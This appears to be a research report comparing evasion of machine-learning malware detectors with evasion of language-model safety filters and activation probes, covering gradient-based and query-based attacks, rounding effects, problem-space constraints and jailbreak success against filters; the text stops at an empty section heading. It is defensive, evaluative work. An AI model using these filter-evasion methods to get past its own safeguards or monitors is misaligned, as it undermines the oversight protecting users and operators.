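# Do evasion attacks and defences from malware detection carry over to language-model safety filters?

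## Malware detectors, safety filters and what it means for an attack to carry over

A malware detector is a program that sorts files into malicious and harmless ones. Older detectors depend on signatures, which are patterns that analysts write by hand for malware they have already seen. Machine-learning detectors learn from labelled files which properties tend to go with the malicious label. A safety filter is a classifier that reads the prompts people send to a large language model, the model's answers, or both, and blocks harmful exchanges. Malware detectors and safety filters both receive inputs from some people who want those inputs to be misclassified. Both also take discrete inputs, made of separate units that an attacker can add or swap but cannot change by a small amount, as one can change the brightness of a pixel.

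### From a file to a verdict

The standard example on the malware side is DREBIN, a detector for Android apps that shares its name with its data set. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, wanted a detector that could run on a phone, so they used only features that can be extracted quickly without running the app. Four kinds of feature come from the manifest, the file in which every Android app declares what it needs: the hardware it asks for, the permissions it requests, the names of its components and the system messages it listens for. Four more come from the code: calls that Android restricts, the permissions those calls actually use, calls common in malware, and network addresses.

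Every distinct item in the collection gets a position in one long list. Each app is then represented by a binary feature vector, a row of 0s and 1s with a 1 for each item the app has. If the list had five items, say camera, internet access, sending text messages, starting at boot and one particular web address, an app that only goes online and sends texts would become (0, 1, 1, 0, 0).

The real list is far longer. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks on DREBIN, where they count 545,333 features across 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious. The mean app has 48 of those features and the mean malicious app has 62. Only about one entry in 11,000 is a 1. The vectors are this sparse because 310,447 of the features are network addresses, most of which appear in only one app, and another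 218,951 are component names.

The vector records whether an app contains a given call, but not how often, where, or in what order relative to other calls. The order of its 545,333 positions is arbitrary, as long as it is the same for every app. Grosse and colleagues chose plain feed-forward networks because the designs that work well for images and language exploit structure that the vector lacks. Researchers distinguish the feature space, which is the set of possible vectors, from the problem space, which is the set of real files behind them. Changing a 0 to a 1 is trivial in the feature space, but the new vector may not correspond to a file that still runs.

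To get from vector to verdict, the original DREBIN detector uses a linear model. Training gives each feature $s$ a weight $w_s$, positive if the feature points towards malware and negative if it points the other way. The score of an app $x$ is the sum of the weights of the features it contains:

$$f(x) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s$$

The detector flags the app if $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. For FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends texts to premium-rate numbers, the features with the largest weights were a message-sending call, at 1.12, and the permission to send messages, at 0.84. A neural network replaces the sum with several layers of arithmetic but still applies a threshold to the result. The networks that Grosse and colleagues trained output a benign score and a malicious score that add up to 1, and they flag an app when the malicious score is above one half.

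Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless apps. A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Arp and colleagues detected 94% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. They considered this rate acceptable because the average American phone carried 41 apps in 2012, which would mean fewer than one false alarm for every two phones. The commercial scanners in their comparison had rates of 0.3% or less. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these figures because malware makes up only 4.3% of the collection, so a detector that passed every app would be 95.7% accurate.

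The DREBIN apps date from August 2010 to October 2012. Arp and colleagues took the labels from ten antivirus scanners, counting an app as malicious if at least two of them flagged it, and removed adware because it is hard to class as either malicious or benign. They split the apps at random, so training and test apps come from the same two years. In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues cite several studies in which the data or set-up of Android malware evaluations introduced bias. DREBIN scores are still useful for comparing attacks or defences on equal terms, but they are a weak guide to how well a detector would work on this year's malware.

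### Tokens and the kinds of safety filter

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. A prompt is a sequence of tokens of any length, and their order matters. For example, "delete the copy, not the original" and "delete the original, not the copy" use the same words but mean opposite things. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents the simplest filter as a function that takes a token sequence and returns 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise. The paper applies the filter both to the prompt before the model receives it and to the answer before the user receives it.

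An input filter checks only the prompt, before the model has written anything. Besides blocking the prompt, the operator can route it, log it or escalate it for review, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open filter of this type. Many of these filters are themselves language models, following the approach of Meta's Llama Guard (2023), which is instructed to classify text against a list of risks. Its successor, Llama Guard 3, has 8 billion parameters and covers 14 hazard categories, according to *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on filters for Polish. The same paper describes Qwen3Guard, which has three verdicts (safe, controversial and unsafe), while most filters have two.

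An output filter checks the model's answer. It can be a separate moderation model, which *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) notes is practical because an operator can attach one to a language model that the operator can neither retrain nor inspect. Some answers look harmless until one knows the question, so an exchange filter checks the prompt and answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, which checks the prompt first and then keeps checking the conversation as the answer grows, a batch of tokens at a time.

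All of these work from text, and the four published guard models that *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares, including Llama Guard 3, take only text as input. A probe is a small classifier that instead takes the guarded model's activations, the long list of real numbers that each layer produces for every token as the model processes a prompt. In the simplest design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the probe multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, averages the results over the whole prompt and compares the score with a threshold. This is close to the DREBIN sum, except that the inputs are real numbers rather than 0s and 1s.

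Probes need little extra computation because the guarded model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model of 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a separate filter of 4 billion parameters. Google has deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini. Users cannot set the activations directly, because the model computes them from the tokens, so an attacker still has to mislead a probe through text.

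False alarms constrain filters at least as tightly as they constrain malware detectors. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds using a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, Anthropic's probe-based system flagged 0.05% of queries. That is a twentieth of the false-alarm rate Arp and colleagues accepted for DREBIN, but the comparison is loose because the 0.05% is a share of all queries, including harmful ones. False alarms have similar causes in the two fields. Most of the harmless apps that DREBIN flagged used text messaging and handled sensitive data, as malware does. For a filter against hacking requests, the harmless questions that are hardest to classify come from computer security professionals.

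### Filters and trained refusals

A language model can also refuse a request without any filter. Developers fine-tune it on selected examples until it recognises and refuses harmful requests, so this behaviour is stored in the model's own weights. Kramár and colleagues justify adding a monitor on the grounds that current training does not make refusals robust enough.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Xin and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations of jailbreaks tested only the model and left out the filters around it. When they tested known jailbreak methods against the model and filters together, nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter. The model and the filters were also vulnerable to different attacks. One method drew harmful answers from the open model Mistral-7B on 99% of the test goals but never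 got past OpenAI's moderation filter. Another worked on the model less than half the time but got past that filter more than half the time.

Published safety scores can mix the effects of a model's training with those of a separate filter. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The company tests proprietary models through the developers' own services, where a filter may be running, and open-weight models on local machines with no safety classifiers. A gap in refusal rate between the two groups could therefore come from training, filters or both. Filters can also prevent a full evaluation. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and many of the requests they flag go to a less capable model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside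 groups could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because flagged prompts never reached it.

None of this makes the two safeguards independent. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, that a detection system's failures may correlate with those of the model it monitors. This is plausible where both started from similar language models. Only a direct test of the filter can show how strong the correlation is for a given pair.

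### What counts as evasion

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it while the input still serves its purpose. An app that escapes detection but no longer runs does not count, and neither does a prompt too garbled for the model to act on. Ordinary errors do not count either. DREBIN detected malware families poorly when they were missing from its training data, but nobody had disguised those apps. Tampering with the training data is a separate attack called poisoning.

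Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker knows. White-box testing assumes full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Black-box testing allows the attacker only to send queries and see the output, which may be a bare verdict or a score. Many levels of knowledge fall in between. In malware research, for instance, a tester may know which features the detector uses but not have the trained model. White-box tests are meant to measure the worst case, even though that case can look unrealistic for a filter that runs on a company's servers. It is the normal case for filters with public weights, such as Llama Guard.

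A perturbation budget is the largest number of features or tokens that an attack may change in a test. In a binary vector, each change alters one entry by exactly 1, so a budget of $k$ changes means that $\lVert x' - x \rVert_1 \le k$, where $x$ is the original vector and $x'$ the altered one. Grosse and colleagues set $k$ to 20. With 20 features added, a malicious app of average size has 82, which is still within the middle half of the malicious apps in DREBIN (35 to 83 features). Xin and colleagues use a formal definition of a jailbreak that has no budget. Any sequence of tokens counts as a jailbreak if the answer serves the harmful goal, however little the sequence resembles an earlier prompt.

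Success rates in the two fields can also have different denominators. In malware work, the evasion rate is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier caught before the change and misses after it. Language-model researchers report an attack success rate, which Xin and colleagues calculate as a share of all harmful goals, including any that would have succeeded without an attack. Suppose a detector misses 7 of 100 malicious files before any are altered, and then misses 62 of the other 93 after they are altered. The evasion rate is 67% (62 of 93), but 69% of all the files get through.

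### Three questions about carrying over

The same input cannot fool both a malware detector and a safety filter, because neither can process the other's input. A detector of the DREBIN type accepts a vector of 545,333 zeros and ones, while a filter accepts a sequence of tokens or the activations that the sequence produces. Researchers say that an attack transfers when an input made to fool one model also fools another, but this requires both models to accept the same kind of input. Someone could paste an app's code into a chat window, but the filter would then be judging a piece of text and what the user wants done with it, which is a different task from detecting malware.

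The rest of this report covers whether the same search methods and defences work for both malware detectors and safety filters. A search method is a rule for choosing which changes to try. Gradient-based search ranks changes by the model's derivatives, while gradient-free search relies on trial and error, chance or the model's scores alone. In 2016, Grosse and colleagues adapted a gradient-based method from image recognition to malware detection. They had to rework it because the malware features were either present or absent, so they couldn't be shifted slightly as pixels can, and because an altered app has to keep working, whereas an altered image only has to look the same. The reworked method succeeded, though less often than the original had on images. Vassilev and colleagues note that certain optimisation attacks on language models also follow from earlier attacks on text classifiers.

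Even if the search methods carry over, the defences may not. A defence might rely on something that is true of apps but false of text, for instance that an attacker can safely add features but seldom remove them. Evidence that a defence works is also harder to get. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. They recommend adaptive evaluation, in which testers design the attack against the particular defence. By that standard, a defence from malware detection carries over if it lowers a safety filter's evasion rate under attacks designed to defeat that defence, at a false positive rate that ordinary users will tolerate.

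## How evasion of binary-feature malware detectors works

Most published tests start with a malicious vector that the detector flags and then search for the closest vector that it passes. Closeness is a simple count. Researchers call the number of positions at which two binary vectors differ their Hamming distance, so (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) are at a distance of 2. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, state the attacker's problem formally. Without the parts that concern defences, it is:

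$$\min_{x' \in \{0,1\}^d} d_H(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(x') = 0$$

Here $x$ is the original vector, $x'$ the altered one, $d_H$ the Hamming distance, $d$ the number of features and $\varphi$ the detector's output, 0 for benign and 1 for malicious. The solution is the smallest set of feature changes that gets the malware past the detector. Testers can rule out particular changes, and many forbid removing features because that is more likely to break the program than adding them.

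Many papers set a perturbation budget, a limit on the number of changes, instead of looking for the fewest changes that evade the detector. Grosse and colleagues counted an attack as a success if it flipped the verdict within 20 changes. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, put no limit on the number of added features and looked for the permitted vector with the highest loss, the measure of a model's error used in training. Even against the same detector, a limit of 20 changes will usually give a lower success rate than no limit, so the two papers' success rates are not directly comparable.

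Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) call formulations like these feature-space models in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. A real attacker has to keep the malware working, but a feature vector has no behaviour to test. The models therefore penalise or limit the distance from the original vector as a proxy for keeping the malware working.

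For a linear detector such as the original DREBIN, the problem has an easy exact solution. Each feature changes the score by a fixed weight, regardless of the other features. The attacker can sort the possible changes by how much they lower the score and make them in that order until the score drops to the threshold. The DREBIN design catches more than nine in ten unaltered malicious apps. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reports that a white-box attack on feature vectors evaded it every time and changed an average of 1.0 feature, so one change was nearly always enough.

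This shortcut doesn't work on neural networks, because the effect of adding one feature depends on which others are present. Attackers also can't try every combination. Grosse and colleagues allowed additions only from the manifest, which still left more than 233,000 features, and there are about $10^{89}$ ways to choose 20 of them. Attackers therefore need a rule that finds a good combination after checking very few.

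### Why image attacks do not fit

By 2016 researchers already had such rules for images. One of the best known is the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image $x$ as follows:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to every pixel, which is how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The method keeps only the sign of each derivative and changes the value of every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. A person doesn't notice the changes, but across thousands of pixels they add up to a wrong label.

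A binary feature is either 0 or 1, so an attack cannot change it by a small amount such as 0.02. For this reason, Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*, ruled out the gradient sign method for their malware data. Image researchers often cap the largest change to any single pixel, a measure known as the $L_\infty$ norm. This cap doesn't work for binary vectors because, as Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) point out in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, the norm equals 1 as soon as any feature changes, so it is the same for one added feature as for a thousand.

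A derivative describes how a model's output changes very close to an input's current value, so it is a good guide for a pixel that moves by 0.02. It is less reliable for a binary feature that changes from 0 to 1, because the slope may flatten or reverse along the way. Grosse and colleagues mention this risk, noting that they could keep each step small enough for the derivative to stay valid in an image but not in a binary vector.

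Researchers have published two main answers. One keeps the vector binary throughout and uses the derivatives only to rank features, changing them one at a time. The other lets features take fractional values, solves that easier problem with the image methods, then rounds the result to 0s and 1s.

### Ranking features by derivative

Grosse and colleagues took the first route, adapting an image attack by Papernot and colleagues. Their method computes the derivative of the network's benign score with respect to each feature, then adds the missing feature with the largest positive derivative. Adding a feature changes its value from 0 to 1, a step large enough that it may change all the other derivatives, so the method recomputes them before choosing again. It stops when the network classifies the malware as benign, when it has added 20 features, or when no missing feature has a positive derivative.

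Grosse and colleagues tested this attack on 35 networks that differed in the number and size of their layers and in the share of malware in each training batch. On 25 of them, between 60% and 80% of the malware that the network had previously detected evaded it after the additions. Across all 35, this rate ranged from 35% to 84%, and the average number of added features ranged from 10.5 to 17.8. The original attack had fooled handwritten-digit classifiers up to 97% of the time. Grosse and colleagues expected a lower success rate because they allowed so few kinds of change.

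They found no clear rule linking a network's design to its resistance to evasion. Three networks with the same two layers of 10 units had evasion rates of 56%, 70% and 84%, depending on the share of malware in training. With one result per setting, it is hard to tell how much of this spread is chance. More malware in training tended to lower the evasion rate, but this may be partly because those networks flagged more apps of every kind. The most resistant network had an evasion rate of 35% but also flagged 5.8% of harmless apps. The network with the second-lowest false positive rate, 0.3%, let through 78% of the altered malware. Comparing evasion rates is therefore a poor way to judge which design is more robust when the false positive rates differ.

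A high evasion rate could also mean that the detector is so fragile that almost any change will do. Testing whether the derivatives matter therefore requires a comparison with random changes. Stokes and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, made this comparison on 2,373,671 Windows files. Their features were text strings and system calls logged while each program ran in an emulator, an imitation computer inside the antivirus engine. They kept 50,000 features from tens of millions of candidates. They tested three kinds of attack, which added signs of harmless software, removed signs of malware, or alternated between the two, changing one feature per step for 20 steps. They ran one version of each kind that ranked the features by derivative and one that picked them at random.

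The ranked versions produced more evasive vectors than the random ones for the same number of changes. Removing signs of malware worked better than adding signs of harmless software, although this assumes that a malware author can always find another way to do the same work. Networks with a single hidden layer were the easiest to fool, and each extra layer made evasion harder. This agrees only loosely with Grosse and colleagues' results. Their two single-layer networks were among the weaker ones, with evasion rates of 79% and 82%, but their two-layer networks had both the lowest rate, 35%, and the highest, 84%.

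Podschwadt and Takabi compared the attacks on a network trained on DREBIN's 500 most informative features, allowing each attack up to 25 changes. They repeated the tests on a public collection of 398 apps, described by 330 permission features. The table gives the share of malware that the network classified as benign, including malware it missed before any alteration. The first row gives the share missed before alteration.

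| Attack on an undefended network | DREBIN, 500 features | Permissions, 330 features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| Random additions | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Additions ranked by derivative | 32.8% | 100% |
| Random removals | 24.7% | 100% |
| Removals ranked by derivative | 25.4% | 100% |
| Repeated gradient sign steps, then rounding | 15.0% | 100% |

Random additions had almost no effect on either data set, while ranked additions gained 27 percentage points on DREBIN. An arbitrary change is unlikely to fool networks like these, because most features have little effect on the verdict and a random choice from hundreds of missing features rarely picks one that matters. Random additions should do even worse on the full DREBIN feature list, because so many of its features appear in only one app.

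Random removals, by contrast, did nearly as well as ranked ones, at 24.7% against 25.4%. This is probably because the vectors are sparse. A malicious app has few 1s to remove, and many of those that remain after feature selection help to identify it as malware. An attacker therefore gains more from derivatives when there are more useless changes to avoid.

The 32.8% is well below the 60 to 80% that Grosse and colleagues reported. Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that feature selection left the attack fewer features to change. The attack's average of only 1.9 changes per app, out of 25 allowed, supports this explanation. If the failed attacks had used their full budgets, the average would have been above 16. Most of them must therefore have stopped early, presumably because no missing feature had a helpful derivative.

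The 100% rates on the permissions data deserve less weight because the test set has about 100 apps (a quarter of the 398), and only half of those are malicious.

### Solving a continuous version and rounding

Al-Dujaili and colleagues took the second route. They trained a network on Windows programs, with one feature for each of 22,761 system functions that a program might call. Their attacks apply the gradient sign method 50 times with a step of 0.02, so a feature that increases at every step goes from 0 to exactly 1. Features may take any value between 0 and 1 during these steps. They chose these settings to make the changes large enough to "not be suppressed by rounding".

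The attack has two versions, which differ in how they round values. Deterministic rounding turns every value above a fixed threshold, typically 0.5, into a 1. Randomised rounding turns a value of 0.7 into a 1 with 70% probability and into a 0 otherwise. The undefended network missed 8.1% of unaltered malware and 99.7% after either version of the attack.

The derivative-ranking method of Grosse and colleagues also reached a 99.7% evasion rate on this network. A similar method, which also changes one feature per step but ranks features by the derivative of the loss, reached only 41.7%. Small details of an attack can therefore change the result greatly, and a test using only the weaker method would have suggested that the network resists more than half of evasion attempts.

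Rounding can cause the same kind of mistake. Suppose a detector flags any vector with a score above 0. A malicious vector scores 2.5, and adding any one of ten features that it lacks would lower the score by 1. A continuous search might set all ten features to 0.3, which lowers the score by 3, to −0.5, so the detector passes the vector. Deterministic rounding then sets all ten values back to 0, because each is below 0.5. This restores the original vector, which the detector flags, and the tester records a failed attack. Setting any three of the features to 1 would also have lowered the score to −0.5 and evaded the detector, so the tester would be wrong to conclude that the detector is robust.

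Randomised rounding would do better here, though not reliably. It turns each 0.3 into a 1 with a probability of 30%, and the attack succeeds only if at least three of the ten become 1s, which happens in about 62% of attempts.

Some search methods are especially likely to produce many small changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the misclassified image closest to the original in Euclidean distance, which grows with the sum of the squared changes. In the toy case, the squares of ten changes of 0.3 add up to 0.9, while those of three full changes add up to 3. The attack therefore selects the ten small changes, even though rounding erases them. It also stops just past the point where the classification changes, so even a slight disturbance can change it back.

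Jafari and Shameli-Sendi measured the effect in 2025. They used MalScan, a collection of 23,196 Android apps from 2011 to 2018, with the 10,000 most frequent DREBIN-type features. Against an undefended network, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 49.45% of the time with the better of the two existing rounding methods. With their new rounding method, it succeeded 100% of the time. The network and the continuous search were the same in both cases, so the network's apparent resistance to this attack came entirely from the rounding.

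Their method sorts the features by how far the continuous search moved them, then sets them fully to their new values one at a time, checking the verdict after each. In the toy case it would stop after the third feature. They ran the same comparison on σ-zero, an attack that tries to minimise the number of changed features rather than the Euclidean distance. Because concentrated changes survive rounding much better than spread-out ones, the older rounding did far less damage there, with 94.88% success against 100% for their method.

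They also built an attack for binary vectors from the start. The Hamming distance has no useful derivative, since it jumps by 1 whenever a feature changes at all, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation:

$$\tilde{d}_H = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to feature $i$ and $\sigma$ is a small positive number. If $\sigma$ is 0.001, a change of 0.3 adds a penalty of about 0.99 and a full change adds about 1. In the toy case, the ten small changes now have a total penalty of 9.9 and the three full ones have a total of 3, so spreading the changes out no longer lowers the total. On the undefended network, the median successful attack changed 4 of the 10,000 features. The attack succeeded on 94.75% of the malware with at most 10 changes and on all of it with at most 50.

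On the reduced DREBIN data, Podschwadt and Takabi got a 15.0% success rate from gradient sign steps with rounding, but ranked additions reached 32.8% on the same network. The lower figure therefore understated the network's weakness by at least half. Switching between deterministic and randomised rounding made no difference in their test, so another of the attack's settings may be the cause. In general, an attack may fail because it is poor, even when the detector can be evaded.

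### Attacks without the detector's derivatives

All of these methods require access to the detector's internals, but an outsider usually sees only its output. Some detectors also have no useful derivatives. A random forest, for instance, reports the share of its many small decision trees that classify the input as malicious. A small change to the input usually doesn't change any tree's classification, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

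In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) assumed an attacker who can submit as many files as they like and read the score of each. Their search uses genetic programming, a method modelled on natural selection. It makes random variants of a malicious PDF, discards those that have lost their malicious behaviour, keeps those with the most benign scores, and varies these again. The attacker uses the score, in place of the derivative used in a white-box attack, to check whether the last change helped.

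They tested two detectors, PDFrate and Hidost. PDFrate is a random forest that uses the counts, sizes and positions of items in the document, and they attacked an open copy of it with 135 features. Hidost uses 6,087 binary features, each recording whether the document contains a particular structural element. (Tong and colleagues call this version SL2013 and use the name Hidost for a later one with 961 features.) Hidost's developers had designed it to resist evasion. When they tested it on 5,000 malicious files, the strongest attack they could think of raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30.

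The genetic search evaded both detectors with all 500 malicious documents that Xu and colleagues tried. On one desktop computer, this took about a week for PDFrate and two days for Hidost. Hidost's developers had got reassuring results when they tested it, but they had considered only attacks that add features. The genetic search could also remove features, but this does not fully explain its success, because 761 of its 2,859 evasive variants for Hidost only added them. The earlier test had missed these too, so its result reflected the limits of the particular attack it used.

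This kind of random search is not designed to minimise the number of changes. The longest successful sequence for Hidost had 85 operations but altered only 23 features, and Xu and colleagues expect that a much shorter one would have worked. Their rates therefore show whether evasion is possible, but not the minimum number of changes it requires.

Evasion can transfer well from one detector to another but hardly at all in the other direction. Variants made to fool Hidost also fooled PDFrate for 388 of the 500 documents, while variants made to fool PDFrate also fooled Hidost for just 2. Changing a document's structure also changes the counts and positions that PDFrate uses, but a variant can change those counts and positions with little effect on Hidost's features.

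Many products return only a verdict, not a score. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) handles this case on the same 500 documents. It replaces the score with counts of how many random changes it takes to flip the detector's verdict and how many to destroy the malicious behaviour. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested another gradient-free attack, called mimicry, which makes a malicious vector resemble benign ones step by step while querying the detector. With no limit on the number of changes, mimicry evaded their undefended network 99.81% of the time, against 100% for every gradient-based attack, so access to gradients made hardly any difference to the final success rate in this setting.

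An attacker can also build a copy of the detector and use the copy's derivatives. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) proposes one such attack, MalGAN, for an attacker who knows which features a detector uses and can obtain its verdicts. MalGAN trains two neural networks together. The substitute detector learns to reproduce the target's verdicts. The generator takes a malware vector and ten random numbers and gives every feature a value between 0 and 1. Values above 0.5 become added features. The generator learns from the substitute's derivatives which additions lower the malicious score, and the random numbers let it produce many versions of the same malware.

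Hu and Tan tested MalGAN on vectors of 160 features against six types of detector, including a random forest, a neural network and a majority vote of the other five. The detectors caught 92 to 96% of unaltered test malware but at most 0.19% of the altered malware. When the attacker and the detector learned from separate sets of programs, the highest detection rate was 2.11%.

A simpler attack through a copy did badly in the same paper, which shows that high white-box success rates don't guarantee that an attack will work through a copy. Hu and Tan trained a substitute network to imitate the random forest and ran the derivative-ranking method of Grosse and colleagues on it. The random forest caught 95.38% of the test malware before the attack and 90.96% after it. Hu and Tan's explanation is that the substitute had been trained on ordinary programs, and the altered vectors soon became so unlike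 these that it no longer predicted what the random forest would do. Retraining the substitute on altered vectors halved the detection rate on the training data, to 46.18%, but barely changed it on the test data.

MalGAN's near-total success with 160 features did not carry over reliably to other data. When Podschwadt and Takabi rebuilt it, it evaded their network 77.1% of the time on the permissions data but never on the reduced DREBIN data, where the network even caught altered versions of malware that it had missed in the original form. They suggest that a larger generator or substitute might have done better. The rebuilt MalGAN also changed many features per app, on average 227 of 500 on DREBIN and 164 of 330 on the permissions data. Its training objective does not penalise additions, so it does not minimise the number of changes.

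The original test of MalGAN also gave the attacker and the detector the same list of features. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes an improved version that builds the two lists from different data sets and needs only one piece of malware for training.

Recent attackers have replaced the purpose-built generator with a general-purpose language model. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) uses large language models to choose which DREBIN-style features to change. Against three undefended detectors, the attack succeeded up to 97% of the time, with an average of three attempts per sample. It may need so few attempts because a language model can start from what it has learned about the permissions and calls that harmless apps tend to use, whereas a random search has to discover by trial which features matter.

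Most of these percentages are hard to compare because the features, the limits on the attacker and the attacker's access differ. A benchmark from a European research network, used in a 2025 competition, holds all three constant. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes its rules. Each app is represented as a vector of 1,461,078 binary features. In the first track, the attacker knows the features, can query the detector without limit and receives a confidence score each time, but may change only a set number of features. Detectors qualify only if they flag no more than 1% of harmless apps, which prevents an entrant from looking robust by flagging nearly everything. A second track repeats the test with altered apps instead of altered vectors.

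## Keeping the file working and keeping the request useful

A feature vector that evades the detector is useless to a malware author unless a working program can produce it. Most of the tests described so far modified only feature vectors, using rules about which features may change.

### The add-only rule

The most common rule lets an attack turn 0s into 1s but never 1s into 0s, since removing a feature is more likely to break the program. For a malicious vector $x$ with $m$ features, Al-Dujaili and colleagues define the set of permitted vectors as:

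$$S(x) = \{\bar{x} \in \{0,1\}^m : x \wedge \bar{x} = x\}$$

The symbol $\wedge$ gives a 1 only in positions where both vectors have a 1. The condition therefore holds exactly when $\bar{x}$ keeps every feature that $x$ has. If $x$ lacks $k$ features, the attacker can add or leave out each one independently, so the set has $2^k$ members.

Their example has three features. A program at (1, 0, 0) lacks two of them, so it has four permitted vectors: (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). A program at (0, 1, 1) lacks only one, so its permitted vectors are (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The two programs have no feature in common, yet both may become (1, 1, 1).

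The Windows data has 22,761 features. If an attack may add features but not remove them, a program that calls 100 system functions has $2^{22661}$ permitted feature vectors, or about $10^{6821}$. One of them represents a program that calls every function, which no real program is likely to do. The rule stops an attack from breaking a program by deleting something it needs, but it doesn't check whether one program could plausibly have all the added features.

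Under this rule, the signs of malware stay in the vector, and the attacker can only add signs of harmless software to outweigh them. This would not work against a monotone detector, whose score never falls when a feature is added.

Stokes and colleagues did not adopt the rule, because they assumed that a malware author could rewrite the code to work without a telltale feature. They could not test this assumption, since they had millions of files and most malware is packed or encrypted. They also warned that removing important malicious content might make the program harmless, in which case a benign verdict would be correct. Their strongest results came from removing features, so those results most need checking on real files.

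Xu, Qi and Evans checked that their altered PDFs were still malicious, and about three quarters of the variants that evaded Hidost involved removing or replacing some content. The add-only rule is therefore a cautious convention, and real attackers can sometimes do more than it permits.

### Vectors that match no working program

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) works out how the feature space and the problem space are related. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns a file $z$ into its feature vector $\varphi(z)$. For software, this mapping has no simple inverse, because many different programs share one vector and some vectors belong to no working program. The mapping also isn't differentiable, so an attacker can't use gradients to find the change to the program that would produce a desired change in the vector.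 Researchers call this difficulty the inverse feature-mapping problem. It barely arises for images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately.

Adding one feature to a program often brings in others. A new function call needs valid parameters and may depend on other components, and the detector may count these as features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features. If $\delta$ is the change the attacker wanted and $\eta$ the side effects, the altered program $T(z)$ has the vector:

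$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

Suppose a linear detector flags any score above 0 and gives a piece of malware a score of 1. The attacker plans to add a feature with a weight of −1.5, which would lower the score to −0.5. If adding that feature to the program also adds another with a weight of 0.8, the real program scores 0.3 and the detector still flags it. The attack would have succeeded in a test that changed only the feature vector. Side effects can also help the attacker by lowering the score further.

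Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a real attack. The attacker must be able to make the change, and the malicious behaviour must survive it. The program must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any routine cleaning before classification. The additions that Grosse and colleagues allowed leave an app's behaviour intact, but Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a check for unused permissions could remove them.

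They also proved two results that connect the spaces. A real attack can exist only if some permitted vector evades the detector. If one does, and the attacker can turn every permitted vector into a working program, then a real attack certainly exists. A detector is therefore safe from real files if no permitted vector evades it, provided that the permitted set includes everything an attacker can do to a file. A budget of 20 changes doesn't meet this condition, because a real attacker could change 50 features.

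The same team then tested Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly over the features, so that evading it takes more changes. Researchers had previously judged this defence by counting feature changes. The tests used about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018 and assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector and only added material to the apps. Every altered app the team managed to produce evaded its target, whether DREBIN or Sec-SVM. This result excludes apps on which the team's program-analysis tool crashed. The team installed and started the altered apps on an emulator but could not test every path through them.

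Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, as its designers intended. But this made little difference to the apps, because a single addition to a program can change many features. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM were much like those that evaded DREBIN in size and similar measures. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting changed features had overestimated the defence's robustness. Sec-SVM also caught less of the unaltered malware in the test set, 69% compared with 90% for DREBIN.

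### Whether results on vectors predict results on files

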